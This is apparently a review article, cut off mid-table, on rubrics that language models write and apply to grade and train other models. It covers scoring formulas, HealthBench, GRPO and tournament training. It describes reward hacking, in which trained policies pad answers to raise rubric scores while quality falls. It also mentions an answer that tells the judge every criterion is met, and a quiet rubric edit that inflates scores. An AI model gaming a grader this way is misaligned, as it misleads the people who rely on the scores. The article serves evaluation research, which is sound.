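# The reliability of rubrics written and applied by language models: generation, execution, limits and attacks

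## How a language model scores an answer against a rubric

A rubric is an explicit list of criteria, often weighted, for scoring a piece of work. Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to mark students' work consistently. Researchers now use them to score the output of large language models, and the scorer, called the judge, is usually a language model too. The judge receives a question, an answer and a criterion such as "tells the user to call an ambulance", and returns a verdict of met or not met. A short calculation then combines the verdicts into a single number.

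Experts write some rubrics by hand, but their time is expensive, and a training run may need a separate rubric for each of twenty thousand questions. Language models therefore write others, known as generated rubrics. Another model then scores answers against them, sometimes with no person checking either the rubrics or the scores.

Rubrics differ in how finely they divide the judgement. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), distinguishes three levels. A holistic rubric yields one overall mark, as when a judge rates medical advice from 1 to 10. An analytic rubric gives separate marks for dimensions such as accuracy and clarity. An atomic rubric consists of single yes-or-no propositions ("gives the maximum daily dose"), so the judge decides whether something is there, not how good it is. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*,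 use "analytic" more broadly, for any rubric whose criteria receive separate scores, including yes-or-no criteria. Chen and colleagues treat the holistic kind as a precursor of the rubric proper, and there is no sharp line between it and rubric-free judging, in which the judge has no list of criteria. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, describes the two usual forms of rubric-free judging: rating one answer on a scale, and pairwise comparison, where the judge picks the better of two answers.

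### HealthBench

HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, uses atomic criteria on a large scale. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote rubrics for 5,000 conversations, with 48,562 criteria in all and a median of 11 per conversation, and that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 acts as judge. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a language model pipeline generated most of the conversations from situations that physicians had listed; others came from physicians' attempts to provoke bad answers and from a Google collection of common health searches. Each criterion belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness and instruction following. Nearly all the criteria apply to only one conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria, which several physicians validated, recur across many.

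Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, print a case from the benchmark's hardest thousand conversations. They work for a company that was testing its own medical assistant, so the example is worth more than the marks they report. A user writes that a patient with haemophilia has a large joint bleed, and that blood pressure is still falling after an infusion of clotting factor. The example lists four criteria:

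- +10 if the answer tells the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences
- −10 if it fails to direct the user to emergency help
- +7 if it mentions fluid resuscitation
- +8 if it recommends factor replacement and gives specific doses

When the judge marks a negative criterion "met", the answer has committed the fault and loses the points. The assistant's answer mentioned fluids, recommended clotting factor without a dose, and never told the user to call anyone. It earned 7 points and lost 10, scoring −3 out of a possible 25. The failure to tell the user to call for help counts twice, once as a missed reward and once as a penalty. If the answer had opened with that instruction, it would have scored 17, so one sentence is worth 20 points. That may well be the right priority for a patient who is bleeding to death, but it is a judgment made by whoever set the weights.

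Judges usually take one criterion at a time. In ClinConsensus, a Chinese medical benchmark that Zheng and colleagues built with 30 criteria per case, the judge receives the clinical context, the answer and a single criterion, and returns true or false with a short reason. If the reply is garbled, the criterion counts as unmet. Rao and Callison-Burch also put each criterion in a separate request, so that a good impression on one point does not affect the verdict on the next. This method requires many requests. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) made 41,180 separate requests to GPT-4.1 to grade 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows with its search results, using HealthBench rubrics. Of those criteria, 28,962 described content an answer should contain (presence-based) and 12,218 described content it should avoid (absence-based).

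### From verdicts to a score

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, state a common scoring rule. An answer earns the weight of every desired criterion it meets and the absolute weight of every fault it avoids, and the sum of all absolute weights sets the maximum:

score = (weights of desired criteria met + absolute weights of faults avoided) ÷ (sum of all absolute weights)

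Suppose a rubric has two desired criteria, with weights 5 and 3, and one fault with weight −4. An answer meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the fault. It earns 5 + 0 + 4 = 9 out of a possible 5 + 3 + 4 = 12, for a score of 0.75. Scores calculated this way always lie between 0 and 1.

HealthBench uses a different rule. It adds up the signed points, so that an avoided fault earns nothing and a committed one subtracts, and divides by the positive points alone. The same answer then scores 5 ÷ 8 = 0.625. The difference is larger for other answers to the same question:

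| Answer | Absolute-weight rule | HealthBench rule |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the first criterion, avoids the fault | 9/12 = 0.75 | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| Meets the first criterion, commits the fault | 5/12 = 0.42 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| Says nothing at all | 4/12 = 0.33 | 0/8 = 0 |
| Commits the fault and does nothing else | 0/12 = 0 | −4/8 = −0.5 |

Under the absolute-weight rule, a blank answer earns a third of the marks because it commits no faults. If P is the total of the positive weights, N the total of the absolute negative weights and S the signed points an answer collects, HealthBench's score is S/P and the absolute-weight score is (S + N)/(P + N). Both rise linearly with S, so the two rules rank the answers to any one question in the same order. They diverge in averages over many questions, because the absolute-weight rule gives higher scores where a rubric contains many faults to avoid.

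*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) phrases faults positively ("the response avoids misinformation") and gives them positive weights, which is equivalent to the absolute-weight rule. Mahmoud and colleagues had only positive weights in their own data, so their formula reduces to the weighted share of criteria met.

Papers also differ in how they treat negative totals. Ravichandran and colleagues raise any negative total to zero, which would turn the haemophilia answer's −3/25 into 0 and erase the difference between a useless answer and a dangerous one. For HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark, *InclusionMed* (2026) adjusts each grade for the length of the answer, averages the grades, and clips only the final mean, so a dangerous answer can still lower the average. Published scores from this family of benchmarks may therefore differ in how they were calculated,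 as well as in which judge graded the answers.

### Measuring models and training them

The simpler use of the score is to measure a model's performance. A laboratory runs its model on all the conversations, averages the scores and compares the result with those of other models. Errors in the rubrics or the judge make the comparison misleading, but they don't change the model.

Reinforcement learning uses scores to train a model. The model, called the policy, produces answers, receives a number for each (the reward), and shifts towards the kinds of answers that earned more. The method has worked best where a program can check the result, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or a piece of code passes its tests. Much of what people want from language models can't be checked this way, because medical advice, research summaries and short stories have many acceptable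 forms.

Before rubrics, the usual substitute for an exact test was a reward model, a second network trained on human choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers people would prefer. Wolfe notes that a reward model needs a great deal of preference data, gives developers little control over which qualities it rewards, and tends to reward superficial features such as length and formatting. A rubric falls between an exact test and a reward model. Developers can inspect its criteria and change them quickly, and the criteria can cover qualities that no program could test. Gunjal and colleagues point out that the checkable case is the smallest possible rubric, with one criterion of weight 1 and an exact test in place of the judge.

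In their experiment, OpenAI models worked from reference answers to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. The policy, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each question, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored them. The training algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely, and the cycle repeated with the updated policy. The standard form of GRPO subtracts the group's mean score and divides by its standard deviation, so the choice between the two scoring rules above makes no difference to it unless negative scores are clipped.

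The best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a policy trained on the judge's plain 1-to-10 ratings. In that version the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating, so the gain did not come from the weighted sum. GPT-4o-mini did the grading in both training and the final test, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain under a different judge. The gain on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, was smaller, at up to 7%, but it is stronger evidence of improvement because the right answers are known.

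Developers try to prevent scoring problems through their instructions for writing rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards* calls for criteria that a judge can assess in isolation. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) instructs its rubric-writing model to keep criteria atomic, with little overlap, so that no answer loses points twice for one error. The haemophilia rubric would not meet this requirement. The same instructions require criteria that a policy cannot satisfy with templates, keyword stuffing or length alone. The rubric-writing model may not follow these instructions, and generated rubrics are often worse than those that experts write.

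This is a worry because the rubric score is a proxy reward, a number that training maximises in place of the quality people want. Training reinforces a higher score equally whether it comes from a grading mistake or a real improvement. Researchers call it reward hacking when the proxy rises while quality stays the same or falls. The model does not need to intend this. If a lenient judge scores an answer too highly, the next version of the policy produces more answers like it.

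### Four questions about any rubric score

Chen and colleagues divide the doubts about rubrics into generation, execution, theoretical limits and security. They call the four independent of one another, which is too strong, since a loosely worded criterion is a flaw in the rubric that appears as an error by the judge. The division is still useful because fixing one problem often does nothing for another. The haemophilia case can illustrate all four.

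The score also depends on whether the rubric is right. If its author had forgotten the two criteria about calling for help, the assistant's same answer would score 7/15 (0.47) instead of −3/25 (−0.12). No improvement in the judge could reveal the omission, because every verdict would be correct.

A judge may not apply a criterion as written. The fourth criterion requires a recommendation of clotting factor and a specific dose, and the answer had only the recommendation. A judge that gives credit for meeting half of a double requirement, a common error in the training runs that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, would add 8 points and bring the total to 5/25. Such differences do not average out over thousands of conversations. In *MeditronFO* (2026), two judges graded the same answers from one model on the full HealthBench set, with Gemma-4-31B giving 59.9% and Qwen3-30B-A3B giving 69.3%. At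 least one of them must be departing from what the physicians meant, though that meaning is itself somewhat unclear. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians who graded the same answer on the same consensus criterion disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases.

Any such list may fail to capture the quality wanted. Suppose two answers both meet the three desired criteria and avoid the fault, so both score 25/25. The first takes five lines. The second opens with the call for help, then scatters the fluids and the doses among thirty other suggestions, several of them irrelevant. A doctor at the bedside would want the first. Adding a criterion against padding would separate these two answers, but it is much less clear that such repairs ever come to an end, or that a sum of separate verdicts can express how well the parts of an answer work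 together.

A person may try to manipulate the score through the answer or the rubric. The answer might end with a line telling the judge that all criteria have been met. In the rubric, a criterion might award 10 points for a call for help "within the first one or two sentences". If someone with access to the file changes that phrase to "clearly", the edit looks like tidying, but answers that leave the call for help to the last paragraph begin to earn the 10 points.

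## What a weighted list of criteria cannot represent

Even when the rubric is right and the judge applies it without error, a weighted sum of separate verdicts may misrepresent an answer's quality. *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) proves that for any finite set of criteria, there is a true reward, meaning an assignment of real quality to answers, that has zero correlation with every affine combination of the criteria (a weighted sum plus a constant, with any choice of weights).

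### The theorem and a case of four answers

Each criterion can be written as a list of its scores, one for each possible answer, with the average subtracted. Two such lists are orthogonal (at right angles) when their covariance is zero. A set of n criteria spans at most n dimensions, so if there are more than n + 1 possible answers, some nonzero list with average zero is orthogonal to every criterion. If the true reward is that list, it has zero covariance with every weighted sum of the criteria, so no choice of weights predicts it better than always guessing its average.

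An example needs only four equally likely answers. A doctor asks what to do about a patient's blood thinner, and the old drug and a new one would work equally well.

| Answer | Stops the old drug | Starts the new drug | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch drugs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop the old drug only | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Add the new drug to the old | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Change nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two verdicts determine the reward exactly, since it is 1 when they agree and −1 when they differ, but no weighted sum of them predicts it at all. Subtracting each criterion's average gives (½, ½, −½, −½) and (½, −½, ½, −½). Multiplying each by the reward, (1, −1, −1, 1), and adding up gives ½ − ½ + ½ − ½ = 0 and ½ + ½ − ½ − ½ = 0. The reward equals 4c₁c₂ − 2c₁ − 2c₂ + 1, and a weighted sum cannot include the product c₁c₂.

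A pharmacist would have written a different rubric for this case, however realistic it sounds. The single criterion "leaves the patient on exactly one blood thinner" has the verdicts (1, 0, 0, 1) and predicts the reward perfectly. With that criterion added, the list and the constant span the four-dimensional space of possible ratings, so they can represent any reward on these four answers. Real answers differ in far more ways than any rubric has criteria, so some reward always lies outside the span. The theorem proves that every list misses some reward, but it does not show that anyone cares about that reward or that there is a reward no list can represent.

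The zero correlation also depends on how common each kind of answer is. If 70% of answers recommend the switch and the other three kinds make up 10% each, the plain sum of the two original criteria correlates with the reward at about 0.45. Even then, the sum ranks "change nothing", a safe answer, below both dangerous ones.

The theorem also applies only to affine scores. A judge that reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating, as in the best version of Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, could account for the connection between the two halves of the switch, but the rating alone would not show whether it had.

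Gupta and colleagues argue that writing new criteria for each prompt avoids this limit, and their system has a language model do so before it scores anything. The system improved on earlier results by 2.1% on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers. Their argument that this escapes the theorem is weaker. They conjecture informally that a system able to keep adding criteria could eventually find one that correlates with the new reward. That is true if it finds the right one, but finding it is the hard part. Once the rubric for a prompt exists, it is again a finite list, and the theorem applies to the answers to that prompt. Someone could easily have written the two poor blood-thinner criteria for that question. Writing criteria for each prompt does mean that one list need not cover both medical advice and short stories, but nearly all of HealthBench's criteria are already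 written this way.

There is also some evidence that real preferences are not orthogonal to ordinary rubrics. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) has a language model compare the importance of criteria two at a time and turns the results into weights. These weights predicted preferences between answers up to 5.79% more accurately than equal weights did. If preferences were orthogonal to the criteria, no reweighting could have helped. The drawback is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of criteria, from 55 for 11 criteria to 435 for 30.

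### Credit without its condition

A weighted sum gives a criterion the same value regardless of how the answer does on the others. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two relations between criteria for which this is wrong. One criterion may be a prerequisite for another, as when using evidence well deserves less credit because the facts behind it are wrong. A criterion may also apply only under a certain condition. For example, a penalty for omitting a medical caveat makes sense only if the answer gives medical advice. The paper calls the resulting error false credit propagation, which is slightly misleading because the judge may have assessed every criterion correctly. The error occurs when the sum includes points whose condition wasn't met.

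Their remedy, GEAR, has a language model draw a graph of such dependencies for each rubric before training. The judge scores each criterion between 0 and 1. GEAR then multiplies a dependent criterion's score by q + (1 − q)λ for each of its parents (the criteria it depends on). Here q is the parent's adjusted score, and λ is the share of the dependent criterion's score that remains if q is 0. The default λ is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for an activating condition.

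A rubric might give 5 points for the correct diagnosis and 3 for supporting evidence, with the diagnosis as a strong prerequisite for the evidence. If the judge scores the diagnosis 0.1 and the evidence 0.9, a flat weighted sum gives (0.5 + 2.7) ÷ 8 = 0.40, most of it from evidence for a wrong diagnosis. GEAR multiplies the evidence score by 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, which lowers the total to 0.16.

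A Qwen2.5-7B policy trained with GEAR averaged 72.6 across three benchmarks of medical, writing and legal tasks, compared with 66.4 when trained with the flat sum. When Lv and colleagues randomly rewired the graph, the HealthBench score fell slightly below the flat sum's, so the gain depends on having the right dependencies. In blind comparisons, human reviewers preferred the GEAR policy's answers 72.9% of the time, excluding ties.

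Writing each condition into the text of the dependent criterion, while keeping the flat sum, raised the average over two policies from 66.5 to 70.2. That is more than half of the gain from GEAR, which reached 73.3. Part of the problem is therefore that criteria leave their conditions unstated, which a rubric's author can fix without a graph.

Two annotators examined 180 dependencies in the graphs and judged 91.7% of them valid, but nobody counted the real dependencies that the graphs missed. In GEAR, a failed condition can only lower the credit for another criterion. In the blood-thinner case, GEAR therefore cannot give "change nothing" the same reward as a complete switch while giving both half-measures less.

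### What easy points can hide

Even independent criteria trade off against one another, because a sum lets a policy make up for points lost on one with points gained on another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested how such a sum responds to edits by scoring an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, editing them and scoring them again. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Adding a needless high-risk test did not lower the reward.

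Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on this kind of sum raised its HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case, one of which requires that the answer not bury its referral to a doctor in verbose text.

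The weights written in a rubric can also differ from the criteria's actual influence on the score. Two criteria that always receive the same verdict act as one criterion with their combined weight, so *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tells its rubric-writing model to avoid overlap. Such instructions don't prevent a looser kind of double counting, in which a quality gains weight because more criteria concern it. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an image-and-text dataset in which 32.4% of the criteria concern visual perception, with an average weight of 3.40, and 2.8% concern style, with an average weight of 2.30. Annotators set the individual weights, but nobody chose the resulting ratio across the dataset, which gives perception about 17 times the weight of style.

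*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) tracked how such imbalances affect training. While the total reward rose, communication style stagnated and the reward from conciseness criteria fell steadily. Averaging within each category first and then across categories, as Tyagi and colleagues do, stops a category from gaining weight by having more criteria. But it also gives style the same weight as perception, which may be no closer to what users want.

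*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a high average can hide low scores on some criteria. In one example, the prompt asks for role play in the first person, and a fixed weighted sum ranks a fluent, detailed answer highly although it isn't in the first person. After training with fixed weights, a Qwen3-30B-A3B policy averaged 8.69 out of 10 over all the general-domain criteria, but only 4.27 on the hard ones, where the untrained model had scored below 5.

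Focal Reward estimates how far the group's best answers already satisfy each criterion, as a fraction P, and multiplies the criterion's weight by roughly (1 − P)². The multiplier for a criterion at 0.4 is therefore 36 times as large as for one at 0.9, before a rescaling that keeps the total weight constant. The share of answers that passed the hard criteria rose from 29.4% to 34.5%, and the answers became about a third shorter. The average over all criteria hardly moved, from 8.69 to 8.70, so it didn't reveal the improvement. On six outside benchmarks, the method beat the best fixed-weight alternative by 1.4 to 2.5 points on average. However, a criterion may go unmet because it is badly written, in which case the method puts the most added emphasis on the worst item in the rubric.

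### Sums against gates

If the problem is that easy points make up for serious omissions, a stricter rule could award no points unless the response meets the essential conditions. Experiments with this rule have had conflicting results.

| Experiment | Measure | Sum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Average of three benchmarks | 66.4 | 64.0 |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Average of six benchmarks | 66.4 | 61.4 (veto), 61.3 (emphasis on the lowest-scoring criterion) |
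| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, Qwen3-4B | Consensus criteria withheld from training | 26.0 | 36.8 |

The choice of tests cannot fully explain the results in the first two rows. A benchmark like HealthBench is itself a sum and may favour policies trained on sums, but AlpacaEval 2.0 compares whole answers, and there the veto-trained policy of Huang and colleagues scored 57.5, down from 63.4 before training.

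Judging errors are a more likely cause. When the judge makes a mistake on one criterion, a sum loses only that criterion's points, but a gate can lose all the points that depend on it. If a judge is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a perfect answer has a 0.77 probability of passing a gate of five criteria and a 0.60 probability of passing a gate of ten. Lv and colleagues tested their hard gate on 300 human-labelled cases. Where the conditions held, the gate kept only 23% of the credit due, compared with 65% for GEAR's softer discount.

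ProRubric, the gate that succeeded, uses a language model to sort the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation, and to rewrite each group as one description. Each description ends with a failure clause, such as a warning that delaying urgent care forfeits the group. The judge returns a single verdict on each description, so it has fewer chances to make a mistake. If the criteria in a group are independent, the expected reward for improving one is proportional to the probability that all the others are met, so a policy gains little from meeting scattered criteria. In a group of three, meeting the third criterion adds 81% of the group's weight to the expected reward if the other two are each met 90% of the time, but only 4% if they are each met 20% of the time. The group scores are still added together, so a policy can trade one stage of the consultation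 for another.

Two results weaken the case for gates themselves. ProRubric recovered 38% of the appropriateness lost by training on the sum, but its score of 36.8 is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that having the judge score the original checklist as a whole, with no grouping, recovered nearly 40%. The evidence against adding up isolated verdicts is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular gate. It also comes mainly from medicine. In creative and practical writing, two judges working without a rubric preferred the sum-trained policy to the untrained one almost every time.

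The strictest gate, which rewards only answers that meet every criterion, also causes a problem in training. If a policy meets each of 11 criteria 80% of the time, independently, about 9% of its answers meet them all. In roughly half of all groups of eight answers, none does, so all eight receive zero and the policy has nothing to learn from.

### Weights that stop matching what training can use

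The same thing happens to individual criteria under an ordinary sum. GRPO rewards answers only relative to their group, so a criterion that every answer meets, or that none meets, adds the same amount to every reward and cancels out. Tyagi and colleagues sampled groups of answers from two untrained policies on 1,300 prompts. Of the criteria, 17–26% were met by every answer in a group and another 20–33% by none. Criteria that could not separate the answers carried 45–51% of the weight within the rubric categories. The human-assigned weights were almost unrelated to how much the verdicts varied.

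GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which stretches whatever differences remain, so the idle weight does not mean that half of the training was wasted. If a rubric gives weight 9 to a criterion that every answer meets and weight 1 to one that half the answers meet, then after normalisation it trains the policy exactly as if the first criterion did not exist. Moving weight away from idle criteria changes the outcome only if it shifts the balance among the criteria that still separate answers, for instance when a category with much idle weight would otherwise lose influence to the other categories.

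Tyagi and colleagues propose a method, POW3R, that makes that adjustment. It starts from the human weights, raises those of criteria whose verdicts currently vary, and lowers the rest within fixed limits. It updates these adjustments after each pass through the data, and each category keeps its total weight. The researchers compared POW3R with a plain sum, a category-balanced sum and an all-or-nothing reward, testing the trained policies on the original rubrics. POW3R did better in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same level of performance in 2.5 to 4 times fewer training steps.

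When no answer meets a criterion, POW3R lowers the criterion's weight and Focal Reward raises it. They differ because Focal Reward's judge scores each criterion from 0 to 10, so two failing answers can still get different scores, while POW3R's judge answers yes or no. Like Focal Reward, *MetaRubric* (2026) shifts weight towards what the policy keeps missing. Errors on a single prompt's criterion are too sparse to guide its weight, so MetaRubric pools criteria of the same severity, such as all "must-have" items, and adjusts their weights together.

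### Telling excellent answers from good ones

As a policy improves, more of its answers meet most of the rubric, and the score has to separate answers near the top of the scale. Zhang and colleagues argue mathematically that errors in this range do the most harm. They consider training that maximizes a proxy reward (here, the score) minus a penalty, scaled by β, for moving away from the starting model. The ideal result multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score/β), so a small β concentrates the policy on the answers with the highest scores.

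For their theorem they measure true quality as a rank between 0 and 1 among the starting model's answers, and assume that the proxy reward only shuffles these ranks. The distance from the starting model is then the same for every shuffle, and the expected true quality is

∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du ÷ [β(e^(1/β) − 1)]

where f⁻¹(u) is the true rank of an answer that the proxy ranks at u. The exponential gives the high ranks most of the influence. At β = 0.1, a perfect proxy leads to an expected quality of 0.90. If the proxy reverses the order of the worst half of the answers, the result is still 0.90. If it reverses the best half, quality drops to 0.60. Errors confined to a narrow band at the top do much less damage: reversing only the best tenth costs about 0.01, and could never cost more than 0.1, because all those answers are good. The assumption of a pure shuffle also excludes ties, which are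 common in rubric scores.

The remedy is meant to break ties between strong answers. GPT-4.1 receives two strong answers and the current rubric, looks for what distinguishes the answers, and adds or sharpens criteria accordingly. The process then repeats with the two answers that score highest under the new rubric. In one medical case, two strong answers had tied until a new criterion required the answer to say that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them did.

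Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers from a stronger model and from a weaker one. On the stronger model's pairs, the original rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time. Refinement with four pairs of strong answers raised agreement to between 47.9% and 49.2%. Ties counted as errors, so agreement below 50% does not mean the rubrics did worse than chance. On the weaker model's pairs, agreement started higher and rose less, from 66.2% to at most 69.8%. Policies trained on the refined medical rubrics won 34.4% of comparisons with a fixed opponent, up from 21.7%. The researchers deliberately used GPT-4.1 both to refine the rubrics and to judge those comparisons, to keep the standard constant, but the policies' score on HealthBench's physician-written rubrics also rose, from 0.30 to 0.35. They kept the weighted average for simplicity and concede that it is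 not the best way to combine criteria.

### Eight answers that all deserve full marks

Ties are harmless when the answers really are equal. Suppose a policy writes eight answers to a prompt and all of them deserve 1.0. If the judge scores them correctly, every reward equals the group's mean and the standard deviation is zero. The usual convention then sets all eight training signals (called advantages) to zero, so the policy does not change.

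Now let the judge wrongly fail one criterion in one answer, which lowers that answer's score by e. The mean falls to 1 − e/8. The misjudged answer lies 7e/8 below it, the other seven lie e/8 above it, and the standard deviation is √7·e/8. Dividing gives

misjudged answer: −√7 ≈ −2.65; each of the others: 1/√7 ≈ +0.38

The error e cancels out, so a mistake over a criterion worth one point in a hundred pushes the policy away from that answer as strongly as a mistake over one worth forty. *SetGRPO* (2026) gives the general reason, which is that all answers in a group share the same centre and scale, so each answer's coefficient depends on every reward in the group. In a group of 16 answers, the misjudged one receives −3.87. If all answers in a group of eight fail a criterion and the judge wrongly passes one of them, that answer receives +2.65.

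Even rare mistakes of this kind can affect training. Grading eight answers on 11 criteria takes 88 verdicts. If each verdict has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 59%, so more than half of the groups of perfect answers would give the policy a spurious signal. Random errors tend to cancel over many prompts and mostly slow training down, but errors that always affect the same kind of answer, such as terse ones, do not cancel. Normalisation divides by the standard deviation, which scales even a small error up to a full-sized penalty. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits this division, keeps the penalty proportional to the error.

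Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, worry that as a policy learns to satisfy the easy, stylistic criteria, its scores bunch together and no longer reflect real differences between answers. In their method, which is related to pairwise comparison, the judge reads the rubric and picks winners among answers to the same prompt instead of scoring them. In the simplest version, eight answers meet in pairs, the winners advance, and each win earns a point. After one or more tournaments, the method rescales the points so that the best answer in the group has 1 and the worst has 0.

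Ranking answers by tournament recovers differences that absolute scores obscure, but it also produces differences where there are none. If eight answers are equally good and the judge picks at random, a single tournament gives the champion 3 points, the runner-up 2, two answers 1 each and the four first-round losers 0. After normalisation, the champion receives about +2.02 and each first-round loser −0.83. Repeating the tournament averages out some of the luck, but normalisation then stretches the remaining random differences to the full range.

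On Deep Research Bench, a test of long research reports, the best tournament setting scored 55.1 after two passes through the training data. The best method based on separate scores reached 50.7, and exhaustive pairwise comparison reached 50.6. But Yang and colleagues tried ten tournament settings, with one training run each, and the results ranged from 46.0 to 55.1 with no clear pattern. Three repeats of the simple version did worse than two, and four did better than either. The ten settings averaged 51.8, about one point ahead of the alternatives. Qwen2.5-72B was the judge in both training and testing, so some of that lead may reflect its biases.

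## Choosing between criteria, direct comparison and error counting

Tournament training keeps the rubric and changes only how the judge uses it. A developer can also drop the rubric and have the judge compare whole answers or count their faults. Tasks where researchers can measure quality independently of the rubric provide better evidence for this choice than the theorem on finite criteria, which does not settle it.

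### Lawyers scoring and lawyers comparing

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026, not the Tournament-GRPO team) tested rubric scoring against pairwise comparison on legal work. The 30 tasks came from a private collection owned by Harvey, a legal software company, and included rewriting an indemnity clause in a client's favour and drafting questions for potential jurors. Legal experts had written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task, and other experts had reviewed it.

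The researchers needed a quality ranking that did not come from either method, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write every answer at one of three intended quality levels. The prompt set six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance) all to "excellent", all to "good" or all to "intermediate". Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience then judged the answers. On each task, a lawyer saw one answer from each level and either scored all three against the rubric or compared them in pairs, but not both. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

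For each task, Yang and colleagues pooled the lawyers' judgments into a ranking of the three levels and calculated its Spearman correlation with the intended ranking. The correlation is 1 when the two orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It averaged 0.150 for rubric scoring and 0.908 for pairwise comparison. The lawyers typically took just under two minutes to make a comparison and nearly five to give a rubric score.

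The gap between individual judgments is much smaller. A single comparison favoured the higher level 66.9% of the time and a pair of rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Pooling judgments widens the gap. Each pair of levels received about 17 comparisons per task. If 17 independent judgments are each right 66.9% of the time, their majority is right 93% of the time, but at 54.2% it is right only 64% of the time. A developer who asks one judge once does not get the benefit that pooling gives a benchmark with many raters.

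### What in the design favoured comparison

The higher-quality answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, so a lawyer who always picked the longer answer would have recovered the ranking almost perfectly. To test whether length had influenced the lawyers' choices, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 lawyers to rejudge 300 of their earlier pairs. The excellent answers were unchanged, but the model had regenerated the weaker ones to be longer. The excellent answers' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

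Assuming that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, the excellent answer would win about 57% of these comparisons if length were balanced. That is close to the 54.2% for rubric scores, although the figures come from different sets of pairs and length may affect rubric scores too. Some of the length effect may not be bias, because a longer legal answer may cover exceptions that a short one omits, and regenerating the weaker answers may have improved them.

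The six qualities also rose and fell together, so a general impression was enough to rank the answers. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026), a review of legal marking, objects that real answers differ in which issues they treat, and that rubrics capture these differences. Yang and colleagues partly answer this objection. They had GPT-5.4, but no lawyers, judge 1,500 pairs of answers that were strong in some qualities and weak in others. Direct comparison still did better, by 58% to 45%.

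A subtler problem is that the team checked in advance whether a pairwise judge could distinguish the levels, but not whether the rubrics could. To confirm that the levels differed, they relied on an experienced lawyer's review and on GPT-5.4, which preferred the higher of two neighbouring levels in 69 and 67 of 100 pairs. With the rubrics, answers from different levels received the same points on about three quarters of criterion-level comparisons.

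With GPT-5.4 as judge, the rubric ranking had a correlation of −0.250 with the intended ranking, and penalties explain much of that. Excellent responses earned more positive points than intermediate ones on average (10.3 versus 9.4), but they also lost more points to deductions (3.0 versus 1.9). Removing the deductions raised the share of tasks in which the excellent response outscored the intermediate one from 37% to 83%. Removing them made little difference for the human lawyers.

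The survey by Chen, Han and colleagues cites the 0.150 figure as a sign that rubric dimensions can be disconnected from the quality experts perceive. JudgmentBench supports only the narrower claim that these rubrics barely separated these answers, and that lawyers who compared whole answers separated them partly by length.

### Agreement without prediction

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, checked a rubric against whether customers paid rather than against anyone's opinion. They studied a Chinese matchmaking platform that sells its services to parents of unmarried adults. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60 sales conversations, all conducted by human agents, on seven dimensions, each from 1 to 5. Of these conversations, 25 had ended in a payment.

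| Dimension | Weight in the rubric | Correlation with payment |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what the customer needs | 20% | 0.368 |
| Pacing | 20% | 0.354 |
| Empathy | 20% | 0.178 |
| Product accuracy | 10% | 0.156 |
| Handling objections | 15% | 0.143 |
| Brand consistency | 5% | 0.138 |
| Remembering the conversation | 10% | 0.018 |
| Weighted total | 100% | 0.272 |

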